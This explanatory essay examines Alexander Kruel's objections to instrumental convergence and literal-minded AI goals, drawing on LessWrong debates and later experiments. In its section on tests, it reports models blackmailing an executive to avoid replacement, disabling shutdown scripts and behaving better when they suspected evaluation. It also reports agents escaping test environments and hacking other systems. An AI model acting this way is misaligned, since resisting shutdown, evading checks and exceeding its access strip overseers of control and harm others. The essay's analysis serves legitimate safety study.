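# Alexander Kruel's objections to basic AI drives and literal-minded goals

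## Who Kruel was arguing with, and about what

Alexander Kruel is a blogger who wrote on the web forum LessWrong under the name XiXiDu. Between about 2011 and 2014, he argued against two ideas about advanced artificial intelligence that were widely accepted on the forum. One is that almost any sufficiently capable AI will try to stay switched on and gather resources, whatever its makers built it to do. The other is that an AI could understand what its makers meant and still carry out a badly stated goal to the letter. Together, these ideas lead to the forecast that a machine given a harmless-looking task will destroy humanity in the course of carrying it out. Kruel thought this forecast had little to do with the machines engineers would actually build.

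Kruel's main target was a small nonprofit, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), which renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. Its best-known researcher, Eliezer Yudkowsky, had also founded LessWrong. Kruel was not an opponent at first. In *Should I believe what the SIAI claims?* (2010), he asked for the data behind the institute's probability estimates, which he compared to what Germans call a castle in the air, with each estimate supporting the next. He also wondered why established AI researchers such as Marvin Minsky were not similarly alarmed. The post drew more than 600 comments, and in them Kruel mentioned that he was a donor. Another LessWrong post, *Risks from AI and Charitable Giving*, which is probably also his, went through premises that must all be true for the institute to be a worthwhile charity.

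After these early questions about evidence, Kruel turned to how an AI would work. His later objections are hard to understand without the arguments they answer.

### The basic AI drives

The claim about survival and resources comes from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. His paper *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) appeared in the proceedings of the First AGI Conference in February 2008. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a machine that can do more or less any intellectual task.) By "drives" he means "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted." He gave a ten-minute version of the argument at a workshop after the conference, and the transcript, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), is the easiest version to follow. His running example is a chess-playing robot.

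He starts by defining an intelligent system as one that has some goal and takes the actions most likely to achieve it. The definition covers any goal and any machinery, including neural networks and theorem provers.

A powerful enough system can also change its own software or hardware. A better learning algorithm helps the system from then on, so nearly any goal gives it a reason to improve itself. Omohundro doubts that programmers could prevent this by locking the system out of its own code. The lock would be another obstacle to the system's goal, and the system might get around it by building a second program to do the forbidden computations.

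Self-modification is also risky for the system. A mistake that subtly changed its goal would spoil everything it did afterwards, as judged by its current goal. So it has reason to study itself closely before changing anything, and to work out exactly what its goals are. Omohundro expects the system to end up with a utility function, a rule that scores outcomes, and to act so that its expected score is as high as possible. It picks the action *a* with the largest value of Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*), where the sum runs over all outcomes *o*, P(*o* | *a*) is the probability of an outcome given the action, and U(*o*) is the outcome's score.

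To explain why an AI would end up in this form, Omohundro appeals to the expected utility theorem from economics, which says that an agent that doesn't act as if it were maximizing expected utility can lose resources and get nothing in return. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, wasting time and energy without ending up anywhere better. Markets and natural selection penalize only the flaws that a competitor is currently exploiting, but a machine that can inspect its own design could look for all its flaws in advance.

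The remaining drives need little more than the formula.

- **Goal preservation.** The agent judges any proposed change to its utility function by the function it has now, and by that measure almost every change is a loss. In Omohundro's *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), the chess robot resists an attempt to make it value checkers as well, because it would then play less chess.
- **Self-protection.** A robot that is off plays no chess. Suppose it expects 10,000 more games if it stays on and none if it does not. An action that cuts the chance of shutdown by one percentage point is then worth 100 games, with no fear of death anywhere in the sum.
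- **Resources.** Space, time, matter and free energy help with almost any goal, and nothing in a goal about chess counts the harm to whoever had them before.

These drives have exceptions. Omohundro lists three cases in which a system would alter its own utility function: when the function refers to itself in a peculiar way, when storing all of it takes too many resources, and when a visible commitment to retaliate would deter an enemy. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* adds an AI whose goal is to use as few resources as possible, and the weaker of two AIs with the same goal, which might destroy itself so that only the stronger one remains.

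These curiosities matter less to the dispute with Kruel than the words "unless explicitly counteracted." Omohundro was describing a default that he expected to hold for "almost every sufficiently powerful AI system," including every system under discussion at the conference. Yet he ended the talk by hoping that careful designers could build machines with human values as well as intelligence. He did not say in the talk how much care that would take, or how much of it ordinary engineering would supply anyway, and Kruel's first argument addresses those questions.

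### Bostrom's two theses

Four years later, in *The Superintelligent Will*, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) separated two claims, putting the position into the form that most later writers use.

The orthogonality thesis holds that "more or less any level of intelligence" can go with more or less any final goal. Bostrom uses "intelligence" narrowly, to mean skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, which does not determine what the ends are. An extremely intelligent machine could therefore spend its existence counting the grains of sand on Boracay, calculating digits of pi, or making as many paperclips as possible. The paperclip maximiser became the field's stock example. It could harm people without malice, because they are made of matter that it could turn into paperclips.

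Bostrom tries to loosen the reader's intuitions by picturing a space of all possible minds, where human minds form one tight cluster and even Hannah Arendt and Benny Hill are near neighbours. LessWrong writers called this mind design space. Bostrom's thesis is about which minds are possible. He doesn't estimate which ones people are likely to build, and he adds in a footnote that the thesis doesn't make it easy in practice to give a superintelligence whichever goal one likes.

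Bostrom's version of the basic AI drives is the instrumental convergence thesis. It holds that certain intermediate goals would help an agent achieve almost any final goal in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. This is easier to defend than Omohundro's wording because the formal statement refers only to "many" agents, and Bostrom limits self-preservation to agents whose final goals extend some way into the future. He also dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. Most people have good instrumental reasons to file their tax returns, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it. He thinks that for software that can copy itself, keeping the same goal matters more than keeping any particular body.

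Nick Bostrom offers three ways to predict what a superintelligence would do. One is instrumental convergence. Another, if the superintelligence was copied from a human brain, is to look at that brain. The third is to ask what its designers wanted, provided they can engineer a system that stably pursues the goal they set. Kruel relies largely on the third method, but MIRI's researchers doubted that designers could build such a system.

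### Goals taken to the letter

Their doubt came in good part from a thought experiment. In Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), your elderly mother is trapped in a burning building, and you are in a wheelchair and can't go in after her. You have an Outcome Pump, a device with a tiny time machine inside that resets time until a specified outcome happens. It doesn't take instructions in English, so you hold up a photograph of your mother to identify her and set the device to favour futures in which she is further from the centre of the building.

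The gas main explodes. Your mother's body flies out of the building at great speed, and the device has done exactly what you specified.

You could add a rule against explosions, but then she could fall from a second-storey window and break her neck. Each new rule prevents one disaster but leaves countless others possible, because the wish specified only her distance from the fire. It left out everything else you cared about, including her life, her health, her state of mind, and any harm her rescue might do to other people. A human rescuer takes all of this into account without noticing. Yudkowsky concludes that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality."

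Much of the later quarrel is about whether the story can fairly be read as a prediction that AI will be bad at understanding people. That reading comes easily, but Yudkowsky rejects it in a note added in May 2024. The Outcome Pump is not an AI and understands nothing. He writes that his point was how much information it takes to describe what humans value, which bears on what one would have to get a superintelligence to want, not on what it could understand or predict.

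The story becomes an argument about AI if we also assume that the dangerous machine starts as a seed AI, a first program written by people that improves itself until it far exceeds them. The programmers have to give the seed a goal while it is still too limited to understand what they mean. If the goal is subtly wrong, the program will eventually become clever enough to see the mistake. But by Omohundro's reasoning about goal preservation, correcting the mistake would then be a loss when judged by the goal the program already has. The program is left with a literal-minded goal, one that it pursues as specified even where this defeats what the programmers meant, and it has reason to acquire resources and resist shutdown in the meantime. MIRI's proposed remedy was Friendly AI, the LessWrong term for an AI whose goals reliably match human values. On this account, the programmers had to work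 out how to build one before the seed began improving itself, since they might not get a second try.

### What Kruel granted

Kruel did not reject all of this. The best evidence of what he accepted is a comment in *Google may be trying to take over the world*, a LessWrong thread from early 2014 about Google's purchase of the AI company DeepMind. The stored copy omits commenters' names, and nothing in the thread confirms who wrote the comment. Kruel probably did, because it closely fits his position and replies to a user who had just cited him by name with approval.

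The commenter goes through MIRI's position point by point, writing, "I do not disagree with the orthogonality thesis," and agreeing that people could use an AGI maliciously, since it would wipe out their enemies if ordered to. The commenter also agrees that human values are probably complex, and that small initial flaws would grow over a billion rounds of self-modification. A sudden leap to superintelligence seems very unlikely to the commenter, but a slow takeover might be even more dangerous, because people would feel safe until everyone depended on subtly flawed systems.

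The commenter makes a limited objection to instrumental convergence, calling it irrational to take over the world for "most utility-functions that originated from human designers." This leaves open that a powerful agent drawn at random from mind design space, and equipped with the basic drives, could be as dangerous as Bostrom supposed. The disagreement is over whether human engineering would produce anything like that agent.

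Bostrom's theses concern what is possible and what a wide range of goals would favour. An objection about what engineers will actually build can be correct even if both theses are true, and examples of strange possible minds do not answer it. The dispute is therefore narrower than its tone at the time suggests, and harder to settle.

### The surviving record

Kruel's arguments appear most fully in the comments under Rob Bensinger's 2013 LessWrong post, "The genie knows, but doesn't care." Yudkowsky told Bensinger that Kruel was not representative of critics in AI and philosophy, and advised him not to be discouraged by the exchange. Some users objected to this treatment of a dissenter. Bensinger replied that he found such basic disputes useful because they forced him to argue for premises he had not examined.

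Kruel's own site is a less reliable guide because he deleted a number of posts and edited others to remove nearly every mention of Yudkowsky, MIRI and LessWrong. He had first offered, in *Breaking the vicious cycle* (November 2014), to place MIRI-endorsed counterstatements of any length at the top of any of his blog posts. MIRI's chief executive replied that he was not sure MIRI wanted to do this. Kruel estimated that much less than one percent of what he had published since starting the blog in 2001 concerned any of the three.

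One user noticed that Kruel's edited posts now attributed the views he criticized to unnamed "AI risk advocates." In a later copy, an objection he first wrote against a specific person's claim may therefore read as a general complaint, and without an earlier copy, readers can't check whether he described that claim fairly. The comment threads on LessWrong are the better source, even where names are missing, because they preserve the other side's replies next to the objections.

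## The argument that AIs built by people need not have basic drives

Kruel thought ordinary engineering would counteract most of Omohundro's drives without anyone setting out to do it. In the 2013 comment thread, he summarized his case in seven claims. He drew them from blog posts that he described as unpolished attempts to reduce his confusion.

1. The vastness of mind design space is largely irrelevant, because humans will create the AIs, and that considerably narrows the kinds of minds to expect.
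2. AIs that humans create do not need to have any of Omohundro's drives, and will not have them.
3. Even if an AI had the drives, it is unclear how it would get from them to a decision to take over the world.
4. There will be no fast transition from well-behaved narrow AIs to unbounded general ones, and humans will be part of any transition.
5. An AI will not at first be intelligent enough to hide plans for world domination.
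6. The drives would interfere dramatically with what an AI's creators wanted from it before it could deceive or overpower them, so they would notice in time.
7. Concrete scenarios of how an AI could take over the world are lacking, and the ones on offer raise many questions.

### How the claims depend on one another

Kruel's list is a series of fallback positions. If engineers choose the design, we can learn little about the next mind they will build from a survey of all possible minds, and whether it has the drives is an engineering question. Kruel argues that it won't. If it does, he doubts that the drives lead to conquest. If they do, he expects the AI to be too weak and clumsy to get far before people stop it. Even if nobody stops it, someone still has to explain how it wins. MIRI's forecast requires all of these objections to fail, so in principle one correct objection is enough to defeat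 it.

Kruel's claims about gradual progress, hiding and noticing mostly depend on one another, so they protect his argument less than separate claims would. If an AI went from unremarkable to far beyond human in a week, there would be no long period in which it was too dim to lie, and no run of visible malfunctions for the programmers to learn from. Kruel knew how much his argument depended on gradual progress. Elsewhere in the thread he wrote that he and his opponents would fully agree about the risks if he accepted a sudden transition to a seed AI, but he did not think such a program was possible.

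It also doesn't follow from human design that an AI would lack the drives. The minds that people build may be a small part of mind design space, but the drives could be common in that part. People like tools that finish the job, and Omohundro derives self-protection from little more than wanting to finish the job. His chess robot had human designers. Kruel therefore needs a reason to think that the goals engineers actually specify differ from the robot's goal in a way that matters. The obvious candidate is that practical goals come with limits.

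### Limits on time, space and energy

The 2011 LessWrong thread *Why not just write failsafe rules into the superintelligent machine?* contains a full version of this argument. The stored copy omits names, so it is unclear whether Kruel made it.

The first answer in the thread was the standard argument that a paperclip maximizer with a rule limiting it to 10,000 paperclips a day would still try to maximize paperclips. It could delete the rule, build other maximizers that lack it, or make giant paperclips that break up into millions of small ones. It could also use an enormous motor to spin the Earth until a day lasts a fraction of a second.

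The commenter did not see why the AI should treat maximizing as its goal and the rule as an obstacle, when both are just parts of its specification. If time, space and energy are among the things the AI optimizes, no amount of intelligence gives it a reason to override them. An AI whose task is to compute as many digits of pi as it can with a fixed amount of time and energy will compute that many and stop. The commenter also found it hard to believe that engineers sophisticated enough to build an explosively self-improving machine would fail drastically at setting its boundaries.

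Ordinary software already behaves this way. A chess program on a laptop plays under a time limit. It would find better moves if it searched for a year on a million machines, but it doesn't try to get more time or machines, because it searches only over chess moves. Omohundro's robot, by contrast, has a goal about how much chess gets played in the world, and its options include any action that might affect that.

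Another user replied with a story about two businessmen who want to make money in a country that takes half of everyone's earnings in tax. One regards the tax as a condition he has to satisfy, so he finds a legal shelter. The other also wants to pay the tax, because it helps his country, so he doesn't want a shelter. A limit outside an AI's goal is like the first man's tax bill. A further user said that a system discards plans that miss its target but has no particular reason to discard plans that bypass a constraint. The commenter answered that they understood a limit to be part of the design specification of whatever the AI was optimizing. The reply was, "In that case, I think we agree."

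So both sides accepted that a limit has to be part of the goal, but they had not settled whether such a limit would do what its designers wanted.

### One million paperclips

AI Frontiers' *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* describes a version of Bostrom's thought experiment in which a very powerful AI has to make exactly one million paperclips. Simple arithmetic shows why the AI may not stop when it reaches that number.

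Suppose an AI's utility function is 1 if a million paperclips exist and 0 if they don't. The AI makes them, counts them, and is 99.9999% sure that it has finished. A person would stop there, but the AI recounts, because checking for a miscount raises its expected score by up to 0.000001 and stopping doesn't raise it at all. The number of paperclips is finite, but the work of becoming certain never ends, so the AI goes on to build better cameras, and then more computers to look for errors in its own reasoning. It also has a reason to stay switched on and to keep away anyone who might take a paperclip.

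The counter-reply is to add a stopping rule to the same function. Suppose the designers subtract 0.000001 from the score for every kilowatt-hour the AI uses. Removing the last doubt is worth at most 0.000001, so any check that uses more than one kilowatt-hour lowers the AI's expected score. The penalty also limits the energy spent on the whole job. Complete success is worth 1, and using a million kilowatt-hours would cancel that out, so the AI would do better to give up than to use more. A deadline works in a similar way. If the score depends only on how many paperclips exist at five o'clock on Friday, the AI gains nothing by staying switched on after that.

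A user in the 2011 thread objected that an AI trying to get as close as possible to a limit will use all its resources to measure how close it is. To prevent this, the designers would have to limit the measuring too, and then limit the measuring of that limit: "So you need an infinite tower of limits." This is a fair objection to a hard cap, but it fails against the penalty on energy use, because measuring also uses energy and the penalty applies to that energy too.

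It is harder to define what the limit measures. A limit on electricity, for example, has to specify whether it covers power used by a second machine that the AI built or rented. If it covers only the AI's own meter, the easiest plan may be to outsource the work or tamper with the meter. The 10,000-a-day rule failed in the same way, because it assumed that a day would stay the same length. Someone else in the thread considered a score of one point per paperclip up to ten a day, which capped the daily count but not the number of days. They thought that the AI would probably still wipe out all life to protect its future production.

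A designer therefore has to limit everything that matters, and measure each of these things in a way the AI can't easily fake. This takes real work, but it looks like much less work than writing down human values. One participant observed that the ancient Romans, listing the acts an AI must never commit, would have left out slavery because they practised it. Capping kilowatt-hours requires no such moral knowledge, but it also protects against less. Tight limits make taking over the world a poor plan, but they don't prevent harm that is small, fast and requires few resources. Yudkowsky's Outcome Pump, for example, got the mother out of the burning building quickly and, as far as the story tells us, with few resources.

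*Chaining the evil genie*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum that makes a similar case for constraints, argues that a sufficiently limited AI would still be useful for most tasks. Taking over the world involves many steps that ordinary work does not, so constraints can make those steps harder without hindering the work. Even a superintelligence is not omnipotent, so the constraints only have to make takeover too hard for it. This argument is convincing for a paperclip order, but less so for a job like running a company, where the owner wants an agent that keeps acquiring money and influence for years and can't say in advance how much would be enough.

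### Whether most goals favour the drives

Kruel conceded that a randomly drawn agent with the drives would be dangerous. Some philosophers have since asked how likely a random agent is to have them.

In *Instrumental Convergence?*, a draft written for a fellowship at the Center for AI Safety, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia whose desires are completely unknown. He represents her desires with a function *D* that scores each way the world might turn out by how well it satisfies them. He then puts a probability distribution over all such functions, fixes a decision for Sia to face, and asks whether she is more likely than chance to choose one option over another.

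Gallow finds that Sia is biased towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve her present desires, or give her more choices later. Gallow finds no support for the rest of Bostrom's list, since Sia has no general bias towards survival, self-improvement, technology or resources.

Part of the explanation is that something can be good to have without being worth pursuing. A billion dollars would help most people with most of their aims, yet few people set out to become billionaires, because the attempt takes most of a lifetime and usually fails. If Sia's only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, stopping to hoard resources would be irrational because it would delay the milk. Gallow's distinction supports a claim that Kruel merely asserts in his list, that the drives don't amount to a decision to take over the world. Control of the planet might be useful to nearly any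 agent, but the agent also has to weigh the effort and resources needed to get it, the chance of failure, and whatever else it could be doing.

The result helps Kruel only indirectly. Gallow assumes random desires and acknowledges as fair, but sets aside, the concern that training an AI for a task makes it more likely to want to do that task. The mathematics therefore can't show that human-made AIs lack the drives, but it weakens the presumption that they must have them. The bias towards having more choices later will also sometimes favour survival, since an agent that is switched off has no choices.

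Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler dispute even the bias towards preserving goals. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, they argue that an agent that drops a goal never fails to take the means to a goal it has, because by then it no longer has that goal. Whether this argument works depends on what one means by rationality, since Omohundro's agent judges the change before making it.

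Results about random goals also don't address the worry that even a harmless goal could lead to trouble if it is very hard to achieve. *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology* distinguishes the claim that most *goals* reward dangerous behaviour from the claim that most *plans* for achieving something very hard, such as a major scientific advance, involve it. The worry rests on the second claim, but the essay argues that both claims depend on assumptions about how the AI makes decisions. Kruel's complaint about mind design space is similar. What most possible minds or plans are like matters little if the process that selects one isn't random.

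### What AI models have done in tests

In 2013 nobody had a general AI to test these arguments on. Researchers have since tested them directly on language models acting as agents, and the results don't fit either side's position well.

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published the best-known experiment in June 2025. In *Agentic Misalignment*, Lynch, Wright, Larson and colleagues placed 16 models from several developers inside a fictional company and gave them access to its email. In the main scenario, the model's instructions made American industrial competitiveness its chief goal. The emails showed that the company was changing direction and that an executive who was having an affair planned to replace the model. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail the executive in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

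The blackmail stopped when the researchers removed both the conflict over goals and the threat of replacement, but some models still resorted to it when only the threat remained. The researchers had deliberately left the models few other options, and they knew of no such case in real use. The percentages are therefore weak evidence of how often this would happen in an ordinary office. But the results do show that models built by people for commercial purposes can act to avoid replacement without being asked to.

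The experiment also bears on mind design space. As Kruel predicted, these models come from a small and familiar part of that space, because they learned from an enormous body of human writing. But that writing is full of characters who scheme to save themselves, so being close to human minds does not protect a model from having the same motive.

Shutdown tests come closer to the argument from limits, because their task is small and finite. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish of Palisade Research had models solve a short series of simple maths problems on a computer the models could control. Partway through, the models received a message that the computer was about to shut down. Some disabled the shutdown script and carried on with the problems. The experiments covered thirteen models and more than 100,000 runs. Some models interfered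 with the shutdown up to 97% of the time, even when explicitly instructed not to.

In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind offered a more mundane explanation for Palisade's first results. The instructions asked the models to finish the problems and also to allow the shutdown, without making clear which mattered more. When Rajamanoharan and Nanda added that allowing the shutdown took priority, even with problems left unsolved, the resistance disappeared in the models they tested. They concluded that the models had been trying to follow instructions and had no urge to survive. Palisade's larger study also found that clear wording makes a big difference. But models in that study obeyed the shutdown instruction less often when it was in the system prompt, which holds a developer's standing instructions. This fits the explanation less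 well, because models are supposed to rank those instructions above a user's requests.

Ambiguity probably explains much of the behaviour, but that is less reassuring than it first appears, because Omohundro's case for self-protection never needed an urge to survive. A model that disables a shutdown script to get through some maths problems fits his case well. The clarified instruction shows that in this case people could counteract the drive with a sentence or two. Kruel claimed that human-made AIs "do not need to, and will not" exhibit the drives. His claim that they do not need to has held up rather well, but his claim that they will not is false.

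His expectation of gradual progress has held up better. General-purpose models arrived through years of successive releases, with large teams involved at every step, so researchers had time to find blackmail and sabotage in systems too weak to do much damage. This is close to what Kruel meant by noticing problems in time.

One reason for caution comes from a variant of the Anthropic experiment that asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it concluded that it was being evaluated. If a model behaves better when it thinks someone is checking, the checks will miss some of its bad behavior, even if it has no secret plan.

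In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both disclosed that AI agents had got out of test environments and hacked other systems, as Reuters reported that December. People noticed, and nothing like a takeover followed, so Kruel's prediction that people would notice in time holds in a sense. But nobody noticed soon enough to keep the agents out of those other systems. Whether people noticed "in time" depends on how much an agent can do before someone catches it, so the answer changes as agents become more capable.

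These incidents also somewhat weaken Kruel's complaint about missing scenarios. MIRI had partly conceded the point in *Request for concrete AI takeover mechanisms*, where it asked readers to help compile a better list of routes but maintained that one can reason a good deal about takeover without picturing a specific route. The request quoted an existing scenario in which synthesized proteins form a primitive nanosystem that takes instructions from a speaker attached to the beaker and then builds more sophisticated machines. A reader could reasonably find that far-fetched. An AI agent breaking into other people's computers is a much more ordinary first step, though it leaves most of the route to takeover unexplained.

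## The argument that an AI able to outsmart people would not mistake its purpose

Kruel's first argument doesn't address what would happen if someone did build an AI capable of overpowering humanity. His second argument is that such an AI would be too competent to misunderstand its own purpose. In his view, malicious people could still use it as a weapon, but it would not wreck the world by misinterpreting an instruction to make paperclips.

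Kruel shared this view with Richard Loosemore, an AI researcher at Wells College in New York State. Loosemore objected to a popular story in which an AI, programmed to maximize human pleasure, puts everyone on an intravenous dopamine drip. He argued that a machine that couldn't tell human pleasure from a dopamine drip would miss most of the world's other subtleties too. It might not realize that a million amps would fry its own circuits, or know which end of a weapon to point at the enemy. "Dumb AIs, in other words, are not an existential threat," he concluded. He called the machine in the story a dumb superintelligence, meaning an AI clever enough to overpower humanity yet wrong about what its makers built it to do.

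Bensinger quoted this passage in his 2013 post and answered it with a parody in which someone asks a superintelligence to fulfil their values and ends up in a heap of ashes. The parody's argument is that the AI can't have been too stupid or too weak, because then it wouldn't be a superintelligence, and it can't hate anyone, because nobody built it to, so the disaster can't have happened. This argument leaves out the possibility that the AI understood the wish and didn't care.

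Loosemore complained that this answered an argument he had not made, that an AI too dumb to understand "be friendly" is too dumb to be dangerous. He was objecting to the idea of a machine that ignores everything people have ever written about happiness when it plans the dopamine drip, and then reasons flawlessly when people try to unplug it. He thought anyone who believed in such a machine had to show that it could exist.

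### Kruel's ten steps

In the comments under Bensinger's post, Kruel set out his own version. He presented it as one specific point that says little about AI risk in general. In paraphrase, it runs:

1. A seed AI that improves itself to superhuman general intelligence is a very small target, so its builders can afford very few mistakes.
2. Systems that people design do not behave intelligently by accident.
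3. An AI will therefore be able to outsmart people only if people try to give it that ability and succeed.
4. Intelligence is useful because it lets a system hit smaller targets in larger and less orderly spaces of possibilities.
5. Taking over the world means hitting a great many small targets in very large, disorderly spaces.
6. Almost all of the first AIs we should expect will be ones that humans design.
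7. The purpose of such an AI will therefore very likely come from humans.
8. It is easier to build an AI that applies its intelligence to everything than one that applies it selectively.
9. An AI capable of takeover will therefore very likely not be confused about its purpose, unless its makers wanted it to be.
10. So almost the only dangerous AIs of human design will be those that malicious people make dangerous on purpose.

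The argument depends mainly on steps 2, 8 and 9. Most of the others are definitions or claims that MIRI could accept without giving up its forecast.

Kruel supports step 2 with the example of Mathematica, a mathematics program. It will not prove the Riemann hypothesis, then a famous unproved statement in mathematics, unless someone programmed it to, because, he writes, "the nature of unintended consequences is overall chaotic." A program can go wrong in countless ways, and nearly all of them produce useless output or a crash. If the same holds for AI, a machine is extremely unlikely to pursue, with great skill, a goal that nobody wanted.

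In a note on step 4, Kruel gives the example of an AI that has to make a chair. It must either know the size and material or have some way of choosing among endless possible specifications. If its measure of success is poor and it can't refine the measure, Kruel expects it not to know what to do, or to search without ever settling on a good chair. In his note on step 8, he adds that working out an exact meaning from a vague one is a significant part of general intelligence. To build an AI that misreads its purpose, the makers would have to stop it from using this ability on its instructions and give it some other way to learn what they want, which is extra work. This point leads almost directly to step 9.

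The chair example overlooks that a goal can be precise and still badly wrong. Suppose the makers want furniture, but the program's score is the number of objects with a seat and four legs that it can cut from a pile of wood. Because the score leaves no details to fill in, the program can always act on it, and it will cut thousands of stools the size of a thimble.

### Bensinger's replies

Bensinger could accept step 9 as worded, because he expected a superintelligence to understand its makers' wishes better than they did. But he argued that an AI can understand a wish without having it as a goal, and that the goal has to come from the utility function. An AI with a literal-minded goal is therefore not confused about what its makers want.

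Kruel's side had an obvious reply, which was to program the AI to do what its makers mean. Bensinger answered that the programmers have to set a seed AI's goal while it may still be too simple to understand "do what we mean." They also can't just tell it to drop its first goal and become Friendly once it is clever enough, because that instruction is also code. They would have to give it criteria for recognizing Friendliness, and if one criterion is slightly off, the finished superintelligence will aim at the wrong thing. Bensinger added that they can't use the superintelligence's abilities to write its seed, because the seed has to come first.

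The timing reply depends on the assumption that an AI is given its goal before it can understand what the goal means. A later commenter on the post cited Constitutional AI, which uses a model's understanding of written principles to adjust its behavior, as proof that developers can let understanding come first. That removes much of the problem of what to tell a machine that doesn't yet understand English, but it doesn't guarantee that the adjustment works as developers intended.

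Bensinger also objected to the phrase "working as intended." Kruel had argued that an AI meant to behave intelligently must work as intended or fail to be intelligent at all. Bensinger replied that every device that has ever failed also did some of what its makers intended, and that an AI can likewise fail at one thing and succeed at the rest.

Kruel thought that programmers skilled enough to hit the small target of self-improving intelligence would also hit the target of a safe goal. Bensinger gave reasons to expect them to achieve the first without the second. He argued that intelligence helps with nearly every goal, so many people want to build it, and even a flawed AI has a reason to keep it. Small gains in intelligence are also useful, since a program slightly better than humans at improving programs can build on its gains. The program can correct its mistakes when its plans fail, but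 no comparable test shows whether its answers to ethical dilemmas are right.

Kruel conceded that step 10 does not follow if the AI doesn't care to learn what it is for, but he thought there were good reasons for a human-made AI to care. He argued that an AI has to care about having accurate beliefs to work at all, and about making plans and not getting caught if it is going to conquer anyone. He asked why it should be harder to make it care about what humans mean. He also thought that it would need information about its task for practical reasons, as with the chair, and he pointed out that each generation of software serves its users better than the last.

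Bensinger replied that it is fairly easy to make an AI care about something and hard to make it care about the right thing. This seems to answer the question about accurate beliefs. By Omohundro's reasoning, an AI with almost any goal will want accurate beliefs, because they help it reach the goal. Having a goal doesn't in the same way make it want to do what humans mean. Kruel's practical reason is better. A designer could leave the goal open, so that the AI has to find out what people want before it can do anything. Whether it would still care what people want once it no longer needed instructions depends on how the designer wrote that part.

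### Why only the goal would be wrong

The ten steps rest on a more intuitive argument about errors. To take over the world, an AI has to solve some number N of hard problems correctly. If takeover was never its purpose, its makers built it wrong, yet it then solves all N problems without a mistake. Kruel asked whether an AI with one stupid flaw wasn't more likely to have others, and so to fail at the takeover too.

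An example with invented numbers shows why this argument is appealing. Suppose a takeover needs 50 independent steps and the AI has a 90% chance of getting each one right. The chance that all 50 succeed is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. If the AI's makers also have a 90% chance of getting its goal right, the chance of a wrong goal followed by a successful takeover is a tenth of that, or about 0.05%.

A commenter on Kruel's side made the same point with a robot that attends university, a test for general intelligence that the AI researcher Ben Goertzel had proposed. The commenter imagined the robot killing a student who blocks its way to class. Programmers who failed to foresee this, the commenter argued, would also fail to foresee the robot breaking its own arm during the fight because it mistook the arm for the student's. The commenter saw no relevant difference between the two mistakes.

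But there is a difference, which another commenter illustrates with a tennis program. The program uses Newton's laws to work out where a ball will go, so that it can move a racket and hit the ball back. When the programmers run it, the racket avoids the ball every time. The program calculates the ball's path accurately, but someone has mistakenly programmed it to avoid the ball instead of hitting it, so the better it tracks the ball, the more reliably it misses.

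The goal therefore differs from the other fifty steps, which all serve it. A robot that breaks its own arm becomes worse at achieving its goal, so both the robot and its makers have a reason to fix the fault. The robot would not see a wrong goal as a failure, because it judges its performance by that goal. If practice and correction raise each of the 50 steps in the illustration to 99.9% while the goal stays at 90%, the chance that all 50 succeed is about 95%. The chance of a wrong goal with a successful takeover is then about 9.5%, nearly two hundred times the earlier figure. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show that Kruel's conclusion depends on treating every error alike.

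Someone objected that the tennis program is conventional software, whereas a self-improving AI could repair itself. The reply in the thread was that software can correct itself only if it contains a correct definition of "correct". Better performance is easier to define in code than better morals.

The argument holds only for faults that appear early. The tennis programmers would notice the problem on the first serve, and a robot that strangled a classmate would not be allowed back. Kruel expected developers to fix or abandon such machines early. A fault that appears only once the AI is powerful is harder to deal with. One commenter observed that almost any AI has its own reason to avoid a late breakdown in its intelligence, but only a Friendly one has a reason to avoid a late departure from Friendliness. An AI that is nearly Friendly would carefully preserve the ways in which it falls short.

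### What trained systems do

Step 2 is the easiest of the three to test because it predicts that an unintended result would be a mess. Since 2021, researchers have looked for failures they call goal misgeneralization, in which a trained system keeps its skills but uses them for the wrong thing.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes the best-known case, in which a neural network learned to play CoinRun, a simple video game. The player starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin earned 10 points and nothing else earned any, so the scoring was exactly what the researchers wanted. During training, however, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, still getting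 past enemies and obstacles as well as before.

Researchers made the end wall permeable to find out what the agent had learned. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time, so it was heading right rather than looking for the wall where the coin used to be. In another game, the agent earned points only for opening chests, which needed keys. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to gather keys it had no use for before opening the last chest.

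*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that showed both kinds of failure. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order it didn't know, and it trained alongside a bot that visited them correctly. It learned to follow the bot. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing sensible, which is the sort of failure Kruel expected. When they swapped in a bot that always took a wrong order, the agent followed it skilfully around the obstacles while losing points, and did far worse than an agent moving at random. Its inputs included its running score, so evidence that something was wrong was available to it throughout.

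Step 2 is false of these systems. Kruel could fairly reply that he meant intelligently designed software, and that nobody designed the CoinRun agent's behaviour. The researchers designed a game and a scoring rule, and training produced the behaviour. But developers now build their most capable AI by similar training, so a rule that holds only for programs like Mathematica no longer covers the AI in dispute.

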